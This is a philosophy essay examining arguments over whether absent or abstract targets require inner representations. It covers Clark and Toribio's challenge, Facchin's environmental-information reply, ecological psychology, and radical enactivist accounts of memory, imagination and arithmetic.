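A representationalist can argue that this point supports the opposite conclusion, since an inner state that does the job of a missing stimulus sounds very much like a stand-in. But something can replace a signal without standing in for the thing that would have sent it. If a doorbell's button is broken and a visitor touches the two wires together, the contact between the wires replaces the button's signal without representing the button. The representationalist therefore needs to explain what the inner state does beyond replacing a signal.

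Degenaar and Myin accept that such an account might succeed. They say in a note that the wider role of a cognitive process might make it properly representational. They do not challenge that argument, but point out that it differs from one based on abstractness. This is a large concession. The examples of the iron and the spark plug show that convergence is not enough, but leave open whether the states that actually guide people and animals are stand-ins.

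### Making the states representational by definition

A representationalist could try to settle the matter by definition. She could stipulate that any capacity for dealing with absent or abstract things is representational, and that any inner state that plays a part in exercising such a capacity is a representation. The woman's habit in the dark hallway would then count as a representation, because it helps her avoid a sideboard she cannot see.

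Degenaar and Myin object that no investigation could then support or undermine the claim that the brain contains representations. The state would count as a representation whether neuroscientists found a detailed map in her brain or only a fixed sequence of commands to her legs, so nobody could learn from the claim what was going on inside her.

They also object that the inner states could no longer explain why the capacity is representational, since the states would be representational only because the capacity already was. This would be like saying that a team is good because it has good players, after defining a good player as anyone who plays for a good team.

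Farid Zahnoun makes the related criticism that Clark and Toribio's case rests on an inconsistent notion of representation and confuses what is to be explained with what explains it. The coffee shopper shows how such a confusion could arise. Her behaviour is directed at tomorrow's coffee, and this is what needs explaining. That she is thinking about coffee is a fact about her as a person, and it doesn't follow that any pattern of activity in her brain is about coffee.

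Zahnoun suggests that the inference is appealing because of the unscientific principle that "like causes like". A triangular wall does not have to be made of triangular bricks, and a mind that thinks about things might not have to be made of parts that are about things. In a separate article, Zahnoun (2020) argues that ordinary language explains much of the attraction of treating representations as items inside the head. People say, for example, that they have a picture or a plan "in mind", much as they might say that they have a letter in a drawer.

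These are good objections to anyone who infers representations from the description of a task alone. They have less force against Lee and Calder or Thomson and Piccinini, because both sets of conditions require evidence about the inner state as well as the task. A representationalist who uses tests like these is therefore not making her view true by definition.

### Whether a habit is a good model for planning

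Absence could be evidence for a representation without being enough to establish one, just as smoke is a reason to look for a fire even though it can come from a smoke machine. Degenaar and Myin make a good case that absence and abstractness are not independent and sufficient reasons to posit representations, but it does not follow that they are no evidence at all. Even if one habit works in the dark without a stand-in, most other ways of dealing with absent things could still require one.

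Schlosser, like Facchin, reads the argument as a challenge, and thinks a representationalist has to show both that representations can explain a task and that it is very hard to see how anything else could. The question then is which other tasks the explanation of the sideboard can cover, and planning is a hard case for it.

Psychologists already separate habits from planning. In *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action*, van Swieten and Manohar distinguish a "model-free" system, which learns which choices bring rewards, from a "model-based" one, which builds up an understanding of the surroundings. They found that hungry people relied more on the model-free system. If hunger can shift the balance between the two, they are probably different processes, so it is risky to generalise from one to the other. The name "model-based" reflects a theory of how people learn and choose,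 and researchers would still need evidence that the brain contains a stand-in.

Schlosser argues that habits cannot explain plans in general, because people make plans that they have never carried out before. Someone who has never taken a holiday may decide to go on one in April, to a place with beautiful beaches. Calling a taxi and boarding a plane may be habits, but she has no habit of combining them in the order this trip requires. Likewise, hardly anyone is in the habit of taking master's degrees, yet many people plan to take one and do.

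He also doubts that re-enactment is a sufficient explanation. Even if deliberation consists in replaying and recombining past experiences, people do not have to repeat it whenever they act on a plan. A traveller who gets up early to catch a plane need not remind herself why she is going, so something else must preserve her decision from the day she made it.

An anti-representationalist might say that the decision creates a new disposition without practice. Schlosser finds this fairly plausible for simple intentions. If someone decides to invite a friend to dinner when she next sees her at work, the decision might simply set up a link between seeing the friend and speaking. He thinks this reply fails for vague plans. The plan "a beach in April" does not specify any particular action, so there is nothing yet for the person to be disposed to do. She first has to choose a place, a date and a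 means of transport.

This last step is too quick. Someone with a vague holiday plan may already be disposed to look at flight prices, ask friends about beaches and turn down invitations for April. But the list of such dispositions has no obvious end. If a friend offers her the use of a boat, or a strike grounds the planes, she will change what she does in ways that make sense only given the planned holiday. A theory that lists the dispositions separately doesn't explain why they all change together.

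Dynamical systems theory might explain this with an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to move, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Schlosser argues that an attractor belonging to the person and her surroundings together would not be stable enough to preserve the plan, because those surroundings change a great deal between January and April. If the attractor belonged to the person alone, he argues, it would need an abstract content and links to further attractors for the steps of the plan, and would be a representation in a strong sense.

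The first half of the dilemma is more convincing than the second. Schlosser is entitled to posit a stable inner state that organises the steps, but Degenaar and Myin could ask why that state must have the content of the plan. If his only reason is that the plan is about a beach, he has moved from describing the person to describing her inner state, which Zahnoun warns against.

Ramsey's own account of structural representations offers a better answer. On that account, whether an inner state is a representation depends on whether the system uses it as a map. Nothing in a car uses a spark plug's firing rate as a map of the pedals, and a fixed habit is not a map of a hallway either.

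The sideboard illustrates the difference. Suppose the woman is at work and doesn't know that the sideboard has gone. A friend phones to ask whether a piano will fit through her hallway, and she says no, because the sideboard is in the way. Then he asks whether his daughter could ride a tricycle from the front door to the kitchen, and she describes a route around the sideboard. Neither answer resembles the movements of her usual walk, but both are wrong in the way one would expect if she were using an out-of-date layout of the hall. When she learns that the sideboard has gone, she can correct both at once.

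A map-like inner state explains this pattern well, but a fixed habit does not. The pattern is also a better reason than absence to posit a representation, because it depends on how the woman uses information across different tasks. The rats that Pfeiffer and Foster recorded are a similar, real case, since the firing of their place cells matched routes they had not taken before. Their arena had 36 wells, so there were 36 × 35 = 1,260 possible journeys from one well to another. A rat relying on a separate habit for each journey would have to learn 1,260 habits, while a map of 36 positions would cover every journey.

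This answer is not a defense of ABSENT or ABSTRACT. It allows that the woman could walk her usual curve without representing anything, and it still requires evidence that a map-like state guides what she does. Grush, who defends representations, thinks different kinds of model will probably turn out to be best for different mental abilities. He adds that the brain may have more than one way of doing a single task. The woman might cross the hallway by habit on most mornings and use a map of it when she has to carry a ladder through.

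## The reply that the environment supplies the information

Facchin objects to the inference that if a target sends an agent no usable signal, the agent must have an internal stand-in for it. The missing information could come from something else in the surroundings, such as a map on a station wall, and he thinks it usually does.

### The premise about missing information

In his 2026 preprint, Facchin claims that the argument needs a premise Clark and Toribio never state, which he calls the informational unavailability presupposition. The premise is that if a target is absent or abstract, and so does not directly provide the information an agent needs, then in general the environment does not provide it either.

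If the environment doesn't supply the information an agent needs, an agent who succeeds must already have it. If the environment does supply it, buying tomorrow's coffee may be much more like avoiding an obstacle than Clark and Toribio supposed, because something outside the agent could guide her in both cases.

Facchin's main example is a traveller called Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport and wants to see Milan Cathedral. The Cathedral is some 60 kilometres away and no signal from it reaches her, so it is an absent target. The trains she needs are abstract targets, since nothing about a train's appearance marks it as the right one. She takes a train to Milan Central Station, changes to the yellow metro line, gets off at Duomo and climbs the stairs, and the Cathedral is in front of her. Facchin argues that because this is her first visit, she cannot have planned the journey on an inner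 map of the city. She follows signs, reads the metro map, checks her phone or asks someone, whichever is easiest at each stage.

The example shows that an agent can reach an absent target using information from her surroundings, but not that she does so without inner stand-ins. In Facchin's telling, she counts three stops on the metro, and while she waits for the third, nothing in the tunnel records how many have gone by. She could read the station names instead, but if she counts, something in her has to keep track of the number.

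Facchin would not treat this as an objection. He wants only to answer the challenge by showing that Clark and Toribio's reason for expecting stand-ins is bad. His argument is compatible with Benedetta's brain containing many representations. He remarks that it would be very strange if the failure of one argument for representations showed that there were none.

### Glasses, scents and scouting

The example of a single traveller cannot refute a claim about what is generally true, so Facchin collects more examples. Expert bartenders line up glasses in the order customers asked for the drinks, so they have less to remember.

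Suppose customers order six drinks, each equally likely to be any of four cocktails. The orders contain 6 × log₂ 4 = 12 bits of information. The data processing inequality, which Thomson and Piccinini used, implies that if the bartender is to get every drink right without asking again, all 12 bits must be stored somewhere until she pours, though not necessarily in her head. If each cocktail has its own shape of glass, the row of glasses can hold all 12. If the four cocktails share two shapes, two to each, the row holds only 6 bits and she has to remember the rest. Even with four shapes, she has to know which cocktail goes in which glass, because the row does not contain that information.

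Many species of wasp leave a chemical mark on places they have visited. A wasp that meets its own mark can move on without any inner record of having been there. This example strongly supports Facchin's position, because the wasp needs only a standing reaction to the scent.

Jumping spiders support his view less well. When a spider has to take a detour to its prey, it first does a sort of dance that brings the possible routes into view, then picks one. Some of these detours first lead it away from the prey. Unless the spider stops to look again, the result of its scouting has to last while it walks, and that information isn't in the branch under its feet.

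People also fill their surroundings with aids to thought. Sudoku solvers write possible numbers in the cells, and designers make sketches and models, much as a language model that reasons in writing can refer back to its own text. In these cases, as with the glasses and the scent marks, the surroundings only store information that the agent put there earlier. This is enough for Facchin, whose premise concerns what is available when the agent acts. But there is still a short interval with no outside record, such as the one between hearing an order and reaching for a glass.

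Facchin adds examples from robotics, including robots without memory that solve mazes by using their position relative to the walls.

### Mines, rocks and hidden layers

Facchin's most detailed case comes from a classic 1988 machine learning experiment. Paul Gorman and Terry Sejnowski trained small neural networks to distinguish the sonar echoes of a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, from those of a roughly cylindrical rock. A mine is an abstract target here because no obvious feature of the echo identifies it.

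One of the networks had no hidden layer, meaning no units between its inputs and outputs. Philosophers usually look for representations in a neural network by examining the activity in its hidden layers. Facchin concludes that this network had no representations, and that the echo alone must have carried enough information for the task.

Each echo consisted of 60 numbers, which gave the energy in different frequency bands. Without a hidden layer, the network in effect computes one weighted sum and answers "mine" when

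w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₀x₆₀ + b > 0

Here the x's are the 60 numbers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A network with a hidden layer computes several such sums, passes each through a curved function, and computes its output from the results.

Facchin reports that the network without a hidden layer achieved "a high degree of accuracy". *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes that accompany the data, gives the figures. Gorman and Sejnowski tested the networks on new echoes in two ways. In the first, they divided the 208 echoes at random into 13 groups, trained the networks on 12 groups and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this until every group had been tested. In the second, they split the echoes into two sets of 104, balanced so that each covered the full range of angles, then trained the networks on one set and tested them on the other.

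| Hidden units | Correct on new echoes, random groups | Correct on new echoes, balanced halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 82.0% | 87.6% |
| 6 | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| 12 | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| 24 | 84.5% | 89.2% |

The cylinder produced 111 of the 208 echoes, so always answering "mine" would be right 53% of the time. The network with no hidden layer clearly beats that, and Facchin is right that it found usable information in the echo. But "high" overstates its performance. With the balanced halves, it got about 28 of the 104 new echoes wrong. Adding two hidden units nearly halved the errors, and the network with twelve got 10 wrong.

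The training was partly at fault. Torres-Moreno and Gordon (2009), in *An optimal linear separator for the Sonar Signals Classification task*, found a single weighted sum that sorts all 208 echoes correctly. This is unlikely to be luck, because a rule with 61 adjustable numbers can fit most arbitrary labellings of 104 points but hardly any of 208. However, they needed the correct labels for all 208 echoes to find that sum. When they trained on one half of the data and tested on the other, the rule got 19.2% of the new echoes wrong, and 23.1% when they swapped the halves. Both error rates are lower than the original 26.9%, but higher than the 9.6% of the network with twelve hidden units.

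The networks with hidden layers support Facchin's claim about information better than the one without. They received the same echoes and got more of them right, so the echoes must contain more information than the simplest network could use. But Clark and Toribio's worry about abstract targets was that a system cannot use the signals directly, not that the signals lack information. The network without a hidden layer, which had no intermediate step, did worst in both series, roughly as they would have predicted. This does not show that the hidden units represent mines, since they might be no more representational than a spark plug's firing rate.

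Facchin also argues that the connections in the simplest network are not representations. He says they are not trackers, because they stay fixed while the network classifies an echo, and they are not structural representations, because each connection affects the network's response to many things and matches none of them in particular. This seems right by the usual definitions. Yet an untrained network cannot do the task with the same echoes. The information that separates mines from rocks comes partly from the present echo and partly from earlier ones, which shaped the weights. Facchin allows for this by saying that the environment is rich in information for agents suitably attuned to it.

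Counting only hidden layers also makes the result depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose an engineer installs the simplest network in a submarine and connects its "mine" output to the rudder, the alarm and the log. The network hasn't changed, but its output is now an inner state of the submarine that varies with the presence of mines and guides several responses. Anyone who accepts trackers as representations would have to consider whether this state is one.

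### If perception is already representation-hungry

Facchin's second argument grants the premise about missing information and tries to show that the challenge still fails. Many scientists who posit representations think that signals are ambiguous even in ordinary vision. A sphere of radius r at distance d casts the same circular image as a sphere of radius 2r at distance 2d, because the image's size depends only on the ratio r/d. The image doesn't reveal which sphere is there, so the sphere is an abstract target.

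The same scientists similarly say that many different movements will bring a cup to the mouth, so the goal does not determine which one to make. The delay that led them to posit emulators also makes the moving arm an absent target.

By these standards, walking around a chair is representation-hungry. But Clark and Toribio accepted that Brooks's robots get around rooms without representations. Facchin concludes that, from the representationalists' own point of view, the robots had already met the challenge when it was issued.

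This reply works well against anyone who thinks that ambiguity or delay always calls for a representation, but less well against Clark and Toribio, because a signal can be good enough for one agent and task and not for another. A robot that only has to avoid bumping into a chair doesn't need to know how big the chair is, and can turn away whenever its range sensor gives a low reading. The effect of delay also varies. With a lag of a tenth of a second, a robot rolling at 0.3 metres a second has moved 3 centimetres since its last reading, while a hand moving at 3 metres a second has moved 30.

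A representationalist can therefore say that the robot had a usable signal and that someone catching a ball does not. She would have to stop claiming that all perception needs representations and say which perceptual tasks do. Facchin thinks that anyone who disputes the assumptions about ambiguity and delay ends up with a theory of direct perception. But one can deny that these problems affect every case of seeing or moving and still accept that they affect some.

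### Ecological information

Facchin avoids theories that his opponents would reject. Other anti-representationalists draw on ecological psychology, founded by the American psychologist James Gibson. He explained perception in terms of affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer an animal, and argued that the light reaching the eye carries enough information to reveal many of them. On level ground, for instance, the horizon crosses objects at the viewer's eye height. If her eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground and the horizon crosses an archway four-fifths of the way up, the arch is 1.6 / 0.8 = 2 metres high, and she can see that she will fit under it.

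No law of optics connects a supermarket with bananas. Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2018), in *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for ‘higher’ cognition*, therefore distinguish two kinds of information:

- **Lawful ecological information** exists when one aspect of the surroundings fully determines another, as the position of a surface determines the pattern of light it reflects.
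- **General ecological information** exists whenever the presence of one aspect makes the presence of another likely. It includes the lawful kind as a special case.

An unopened beer can on a table illustrates how information can depend on laws or on conventions. The light in the room carries information about the can because of the laws of optics, and the can carries information about beer because of the conventions of brewing, though a mistake at the brewery could have filled it with water. Someone who sees the can is thereby in touch with beer that she cannot see. Similarly, a shadow on the ground can prepare an animal for a bird of prey, even though the shadow occasionally belongs to a toy kite. Bruineberg and colleagues insist that such information consists only of the regularities, and that no signal carries a meaning.

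Some ecological psychologists accept only the lawful kind of information. *Higher order affordances* defends the view that all affordances lawfully structure the energy around an animal, so the animal can perceive them directly. On this view, many affordances arise from relations between other affordances, and these higher-order affordances account for much of what psychologists usually call remembering or imagining. The broader notion of information seems more realistic for cases like bananas and beer, but it raises a problem that the lawful notion avoids.

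The regularity between the supermarket and bananas exists whether or not a given shopper has come across it, but it guides her only if she has learned it. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that she depends on her skills and learning history. So something in her has changed, which reopens the old dispute about whether such a change is a stand-in. If the bananas have sold out, she was ready for something that is not there. It is natural to say that her expectation was wrong, since the regularity allows for exceptions and still holds.

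That is awkward for Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), because *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* treats the possibility of being wrong as characteristic of stand-ins. Their example is someone who remembers the green walls of her childhood home as blue. They could reply that being ready for bananas is a bodily preparation to act, which can turn out badly without being false, as when a boxer ducks too early. This reply is plausible for reaching and ducking, but harder to apply to a shopper who tells a friend on the phone that the shop has bananas.

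Bruineberg and colleagues extend their approach furthest when they apply it to architects. They claim that the future behaviour of visitors can guide an architect planning an exhibition, although no visitor has come yet and the rooms may not exist. She has seen how people move through galleries, and her drawings and models show her where they might get stuck. Kiverstein and Rietveld, who give the general theory behind this, think that planning and imagining grow out of simpler skills and differ from them mainly in how far they extend in space and time. On their view, the agent carries out shorter activities as part of longer ones. For example, an architect moves a doorway on a drawing to plan a room, and plans the room to prepare an exhibition. The practices and materials around her keep these activities directed at the exhibition.

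This is a good description of how architects work, and it is useful to anyone who thought they designed entirely in their heads. It is incomplete as an explanation, and Kiverstein and Rietveld say that they have not dealt with every dimension of the challenge and mainly offer a new way of thinking about it. The architect has learned regularities about past visitors in other buildings, and she has to combine them for a building nobody has walked through. The theory does not yet explain how she does that, and although her drawings help a great deal, they are representations.

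### Signs need readers

An opponent of Facchin can make the same point about Milan. The signs and maps that guide Benedetta are public representations, and she has to interpret them, because the shape of an exit sign does not by itself lead anyone to an exit. She also has to pick out the metro sign from among those for taxis, toilets and car hire. The opponent may conclude that she uses inner representations to do both, in which case the signs do not remove the need for inner representations.

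Facchin replies that he never promised a non-representational explanation of how Benedetta uses signs. His premise concerns only whether her surroundings make the information available, and he asks what else signs could be for. He points out that Clark himself later stressed that external aids can make an appeal to inner representations redundant, though Clark did not conclude that all such appeals are redundant.

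He also argues that selecting a signal need not involve representations. A female cricket finds a male by walking towards his song, which she has to pick out from other noise. The shape of her hearing apparatus does this by letting through little except male song. Barbara Webb built a robot that works in a similar way. Facchin adds that representations would not obviously do better. If Benedetta needed an inner representation to know which sign to trust, she would need something else to know which inner representation to trust.

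The regress is a good reason not to treat "she represents it" as a complete explanation. The comparison with the cricket is weaker. A cricket's ears suit one kind of signal for its whole life, while Benedetta can follow any of a hundred signs depending on what she wants that morning. She has no use for the toilet sign at ten o'clock but follows it at eleven, and since the sign is the same both times, something else must explain the difference.

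Benedetta's surroundings supply only part of the information she needs. They supply the route, but nothing in the airport indicates that she is going to the Cathedral. A traveller beside her, with the same signs in view, may be on her way to a trade fair. Benedetta has to keep hold of her destination through an hour or so of trains and platforms, much as Schlosser's holidaymaker has to keep hold of her plan until April. She could write "Duomo" on her hand, but most travellers don't. The premise Facchin attacks is therefore false about the route but true about the goal. He can still say that a lasting inner state might keep her on course for the Cathedral without representing it.

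### Dreaming, recall and the word "generally"

Someone who dreams of her old school, or lies in the dark recalling a friend's face, is thinking about something absent without help from signs or glasses. Facchin mentions dreaming in a note and concedes that such cases are hard to explain without representations. He calls them exceptional, because people do not usually think so passively or in such bare surroundings. He gives a similar answer about remembering an event without an external prompt. He thinks a few cases that fit the premise cannot make it true, because the premise is a general claim.

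He is probably right that thinking in a bare environment is unusual. But surroundings can be full of information without containing any about the target. A bathroom has labels, mirrors and a view of the street, but none of them helps someone in the shower work out what to say to her landlord. Thinking without information about the target in one's surroundings is a normal part of most days.

A more serious difficulty is that Facchin refutes a stronger premise than Clark and Toribio's argument requires. To show that sweeping anti-representationalism is premature, they need only some tasks that people manage without help from their surroundings and that nobody has explained without stand-ins. These tasks need not be typical. Facchin thinks that if the premise fails, anti-representationalists may extend their successes with robots to representation-hungry tasks. But they may extend them only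 to tasks in which the surroundings supply the information, and recalling a face in the dark is not such a task.

Facchin does establish that absence and abstractness are poor guides to where to look for stand-ins. He suggests that stand-ins seem unavoidable partly because researchers often study a thinker in isolation from her surroundings, and then need something inside her to reconnect her to the world. The remedy is to vary the surroundings and see what the thinker can still do. Researchers could give the bartender identical tumblers. Or, once Benedetta is home, they could put her in a room with no phone or map and ask her to draw the way from Malpensa to the Cathedral and say what she would do if the yellow line were closed. If she can, she is no longer getting the answer from the signs in Milan.

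### Truly complex cognition

J. D. Grayot's article *Representation hunger* (2025) instead reformulates the challenge so that it concerns "truly complex cognition". Such a move is understandable, because few people worry about explaining how a shopper pushes a trolley, but many think that anti-representationalists struggle to explain how people reason about justice or prove a theorem.

Facchin replies that Grayot is mistaken. Clark and Toribio spent about two pages saying which tasks they meant, and Clark went on writing about absent and abstract targets for years afterwards. If they had meant high-level or complex thinking, they could have said so. This is convincing as a reading of the 1994 paper, but it does not show that the reformulated challenge is a bad one, because a critic can raise a problem that Clark and Toribio did not.

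A better reason for doubt is that a task's complexity doesn't determine how much the environment helps with it. A hard sudoku is complex, yet the grid holds most of what the solver has worked out so far. Recalling the colour of a front door is simple, but there may be nothing in the room to help. If the argument for stand-ins depends on where the information comes from, the front door is harder for anti-representationalists to explain than the sudoku. Anyone who bases the argument on complexity instead would have to explain what complex thinking requires that pencil marks and practised habits cannot provide.

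Facchin adds that anti-representationalists would be prepared even for the reformulated challenge, since they have published accounts of pretence, mathematics, imagination and decision-making. These accounts may not explain the capacities, but they do address imagination and calculation directly, including when the thinker has nothing in front of her to consult.

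## The view that remembering, imagining and calculating need no inner content

Someone who recalls a friend's face in the dark has no external aid, such as a map or label, to consult. Radical enactivists think she still doesn't need an internal representation of the face. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin set out this view in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017). They hold that the basic forms of perceiving, imagining and remembering consist in an organism actively interacting with its surroundings, and that this does not require the brain to store descriptions of the world.

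Defenders of this view use "content" in a demanding sense. A state has content only if the world has to be a certain way for the state to be true or accurate. A weather forecast has content in this sense, but wet pavement does not, even though it is a good sign of rain.

### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin's main argument is a challenge to explain, in terms natural science already accepts, how a physical state can be true or false, or refer to anything. They call this the hard problem of content. A review of *Radicalizing Enactivism* also lists accuracy and logical properties among the features that need explaining.

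Scientists have a legitimate notion of information as lawful covariation, such as that between a tree's rings and its age. But covariation alone does not make anything true or false. Suppose a fifty-year-old tree formed no ring in a year of severe drought, and a forester counts 49 rings and concludes that the tree is 49. The only error is in the forester's conclusion, because the rings themselves are neither true nor false.

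Covariation is not yet reference either, because it has no direction. Mutual information is symmetric:

I(X; Y) = I(Y; X)

The tree's age and its rings therefore carry the same amount of information about each other. But reference usually goes only one way, as when a portrait is about a queen but the queen is not about the portrait.

Hutto and Peeters (2018), in *The Roots of Remembering*, pose a dilemma for anyone who explains memory by stored information. If the information is covariation, it is a relation between two states of affairs, and they cannot see how a brain could extract a relation from the world and encode it. If it is something richer than covariation, it needs to be explained in scientifically respectable terms, and they think nobody has done so.

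The first half of the dilemma is less troubling than it sounds. Thomson and Piccinini's argument from information theory requires only that a brain, like wood, change in a way that depends on what happened. The brain doesn't have to extract a relation from the world. But a state that preserves information in this sense need not be true or false, so radical enactivists can accept the inequality and still deny that the state has content.

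Miłkowski replies that philosophers solved the hard problem of content several decades ago and that Hutto and Myin's book is out of date. Many proposed solutions add biological function to covariation. If a state in a frog's brain has the function of detecting flies, a passing pellet can trigger it by mistake, which looks like error. Hutto and Myin accept that organisms have such functions but deny that these are enough for content. On their view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has missed its target without believing anything false.

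Ramsey (2025) argues that the hard problem of content is neither hard nor about content. Starting from function, which he also separates from content in *Untangling two questions about mental representation* (2016), removes some of the mystery. A mousetrap is for catching mice even in a house that has none, and a draught can set it off. Nobody needs a special theory to explain how it can be directed at absent mice or go wrong. However, a mousetrap set off by a draught has not made a false claim, so Hutto and Myin can say that truth still needs explaining.

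Goncalves dissolves the problem differently, by treating the content of hidden brain states as a practical tool for scientific modelling rather than a property of the states themselves. This resembles Richmond's approach to neuroscience. Goncalves's view removes the need to find content in the brain, but it also gives up the claim that such content explains why a shopper reaches the coffee.

### Content that arrives with language

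Hutto and Myin distinguish two levels of mind. Basic minds, such as those of animals and infants, are directed at things without describing them, as when an animal walks to a water hole. Other minds are built on basic ones through language and culture, and only these have thoughts that can be true or false. Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, say this separates being directed at an object from having content about it, which philosophers have usually treated as the same thing.

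A child learning to talk suggests how content might arise. She points at a cow and says "dog", and her father corrects her. After enough corrections, she can make a claim that is wrong by standards she shares with other people, even if the mistake does her no harm, whereas the frog has no such standards and can only fail to catch its fly.

This is a plausible account of how a child joins an existing practice, but it doesn't explain how the practice began. The father can correct her because he already takes "dog" to be about dogs, but the first people who could correct others this way must have had parents whose minds had no content. *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content* raises a version of this objection, that radical enactivists assume creatures can move from directedness to content but don't explain in detail how. They also need to explain why social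 correction produces content when biological function doesn't. If they can't, their hard problem arises for sentences as much as for brains.

Hutto and Myin could avoid the difficulty by denying that anything is ever true or false. According to another review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, they call that position "really radical enactivism" and think it goes too far. Their rejection is sensible, since anyone who asserted the position would be claiming that it was true.

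### Remembering as re-enactment

Hutto and Peeters apply the view to memory, beginning with evidence that memory would be a poor archive. People often recall a scene as an onlooker would have seen it. They remember scenes as extending further than what they saw, misjudge how long ago things happened, and can come to remember events that never took place. Recalling the past and imagining the future also involve very similar patterns of brain activity.

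These findings count against the idea that memory replays a faithful recording, but they are weaker evidence against stored content, since stored content can be inaccurate. Michaelian and Sant'Anna point out in *Memory without content* that many mainstream theorists already accept that people reconstruct the past when they remember it. Radical enactivists differ in claiming that nothing with content survives between the experience and the memory.

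The claim is easiest to accept for skills. Someone who gets on a bicycle after ten years resumes an old pattern of movement and adjusts it to the new bicycle, without having to recall any earlier ride. Most philosophers of memory probably agree that she retrieves no stored content. Hutto and Peeters think that remembering facts and events works in basically the same way. They adopt Felipe De Brigard's idea that a memory trace is a disposition of brain regions to reactivate, given the right cue, in roughly the pattern they had during the original experience. The experience strengthens some connections, and only these changes remain until a later cue sets off the pattern.

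Hutto and Peeters give the example of actors in Shakespeare's time, some of whom had to master about 71 roles. The scholar Evelyn Tribble explains this partly by saying that actors offloaded information onto the playhouse, the other players, and sheets listing entrances and cues. Hutto and Peeters ask which information they offloaded and how it got back into the performance. They find it simpler to say that practised actors in a familiar theatre could reliably produce their lines. This explanation works fairly well for lines, because an actor mostly has to say them in a fixed order. It doesn't cover how he would answer a friend who asked him at supper why his character had left Verona.

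Kourken Michaelian had earlier given an example that is harder for this view to explain. Someone remembers that it has been sunny every day for a week, infers that it will be sunny today, and leaves her umbrella at home. The memory affects what she does only through her reasoning, and Michaelian thought explaining this required stored information. Hutto and Peeters reply that she may re-enact something she did on each of several days and then judge that the week was sunny. On their account, the judgement has content, but she forms it on the spot rather than retrieving stored content.

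This explains where the judgement could come from. But the re-enactments have to be sunny because the days were sunny, and they have to lead her to a conclusion about the weather and not about lunch. In their joint paper, Michaelian and Sant'Anna admit that it is unclear how anyone who denies stored content can explain all the ways in which memory feeds into reasoning and behaviour, which they call a major challenge. Neumann draws the opposite conclusion from memory in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*. She argues that, because of the nature of human memory, people have to represent the world to interact with it, unlike behaviour-based robots.

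### What ties a memory to one event

Remembering a particular dinner is different from knowing what dinners are like. Sant'Anna (2021) notes in *Mnemonic Causation, Construction, and the Particularity of Episodic Memory* that philosophers have largely taken this difference for granted because the classical causal theory of memory seems to explain it easily. On that theory, an experience leaves a trace with content, and the trace later produces a memory of the event that caused it. If traces have no content, something else has to connect the memory to the right dinner.

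Denis Perrin answers with an analogy, which Michaelian and Sant'Anna quote. Someone who assembles one jigsaw puzzle and then an identical copy will probably be faster the second time, even though she uses none of the pieces from the first box. Similarly, perceiving an event could make the brain better at constructing a memory of it later without passing on any part of the original experience.

A tiny network shows how this could work. Suppose its output is

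y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and that it has to give 8 in response to the cue (1, 1), which comes from one dinner, and 2 in response to the cue (1, −1), which comes from another. The only weights that do this are w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 3. Neither weight is a record of the first dinner or of the second. If the second dinner had called for 4 instead of 2, both weights would have been different (6 and 2), but the cue from the first dinner would still have produced 8.

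Perrin is therefore right that a system can respond correctly to a particular past event without keeping a separate item for it. He goes further and argues that a trace spread over many connections stores no content. The example supports this less clearly, because the two weights together preserve everything the network needs to tell the dinners apart. A defender of stored content could say that the pair represents both dinners.

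Real memories also have many causes. After thirty birthday parties, the connections behind a memory of one party will have been shaped partly by several others, so their causal history may not identify a single party. Michaelian and Sant'Anna describe two responses. A causal theorist can insist that the experience of the party helped to create the disposition. A simulation theorist, who holds that remembering is a kind of imagining, can drop this requirement and say that a genuine memory only has to come from a reliable process, even if the experience of the party contributed nothing to it.

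Hutto also appeals to public narrative. Children begin to tell stories about past and future events with their parents after about age three, and he thinks this is how they learn to take an imagined scene as standing for a particular event in their past. Narrative could well establish which party someone means, for example by placing it in the year her grandmother came. But it can't give her the colour of the cake unless someone else tells her or her brain has preserved some difference between that party and the rest.

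One could object that a disposition to produce a certain content already carries that content. Michaelian and Sant'Anna suggest replying that a disposition is not the sort of thing that could store anything. This reply depends a good deal on what "store" means. The disposition's physical basis is a set of connections in the brain, and those connections could be a vehicle for content even if the disposition itself is not.

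### Imagining without accuracy

Hutto and Peeters treat imagining as re-enacted perception, as Degenaar and Myin do, and add an argument about accuracy. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, but some philosophers doubt that mental images are, since someone who idly pictures a purple horse has not made a mistake. If images have no accuracy conditions, they have no content in Hutto and Myin's sense. Hutto and Peeters claim only that images might lack content, and that vivid experience alone would not show otherwise.

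Public narrative also helps to distinguish remembering from imagining, and this is one of the more persuasive parts of the view. The same image of a beach could belong to a memory of last summer, a plan for April or a daydream. Nothing in the image determines which, but what the person says about it and does next can.

This view is less persuasive when someone uses an image to find something out. Suppose a woman in a furniture shop pictures a sofa under her living-room window and decides that it will fit. At home, the sofa turns out to be ten centimetres too tall, because she had pictured the window too high. If she would also have misjudged a bookcase and a piano by ten centimetres, it is natural to say that the image itself was inaccurate, although a radical enactivist can say that only her judgement was false. The same pattern of linked errors made a map a better explanation than a habit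 in the case of the woman with the missing sideboard.

### Arithmetic as skill with public symbols

Re-enactment does not obviously apply to numbers, because nobody has perceived the number 3 the way people perceive sofas. Karim Zahidi and Myin therefore start their account of arithmetic with skill in using public symbols. Pupils learn to recite number words in order, pair them with objects, write sums in columns and correct one another's work. Someone who solves x² = 9 uses steps she learned this way, so she need not consult an inner stand-in for 3.

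Infants and many animals respond to quantity without having learned any symbols. Psychologists often attribute this to a number sense that represents approximate quantities. Jones, Zahidi and Hutto agree that people can directly perceive number but deny that a system for representing it is needed to explain this. Pantsar (2023), in *On Radical Enactivist Accounts of Arithmetical Cognition*, reviews the evidence and concludes that radical enactivists can make their account consistent with it, though the question needs more research. He also finds the account compatible with theories that arithmetic develops from these early abilities through structured teaching. Those theories do not imply radical enactivism, so evidence for them does not show that inner representations are absent.

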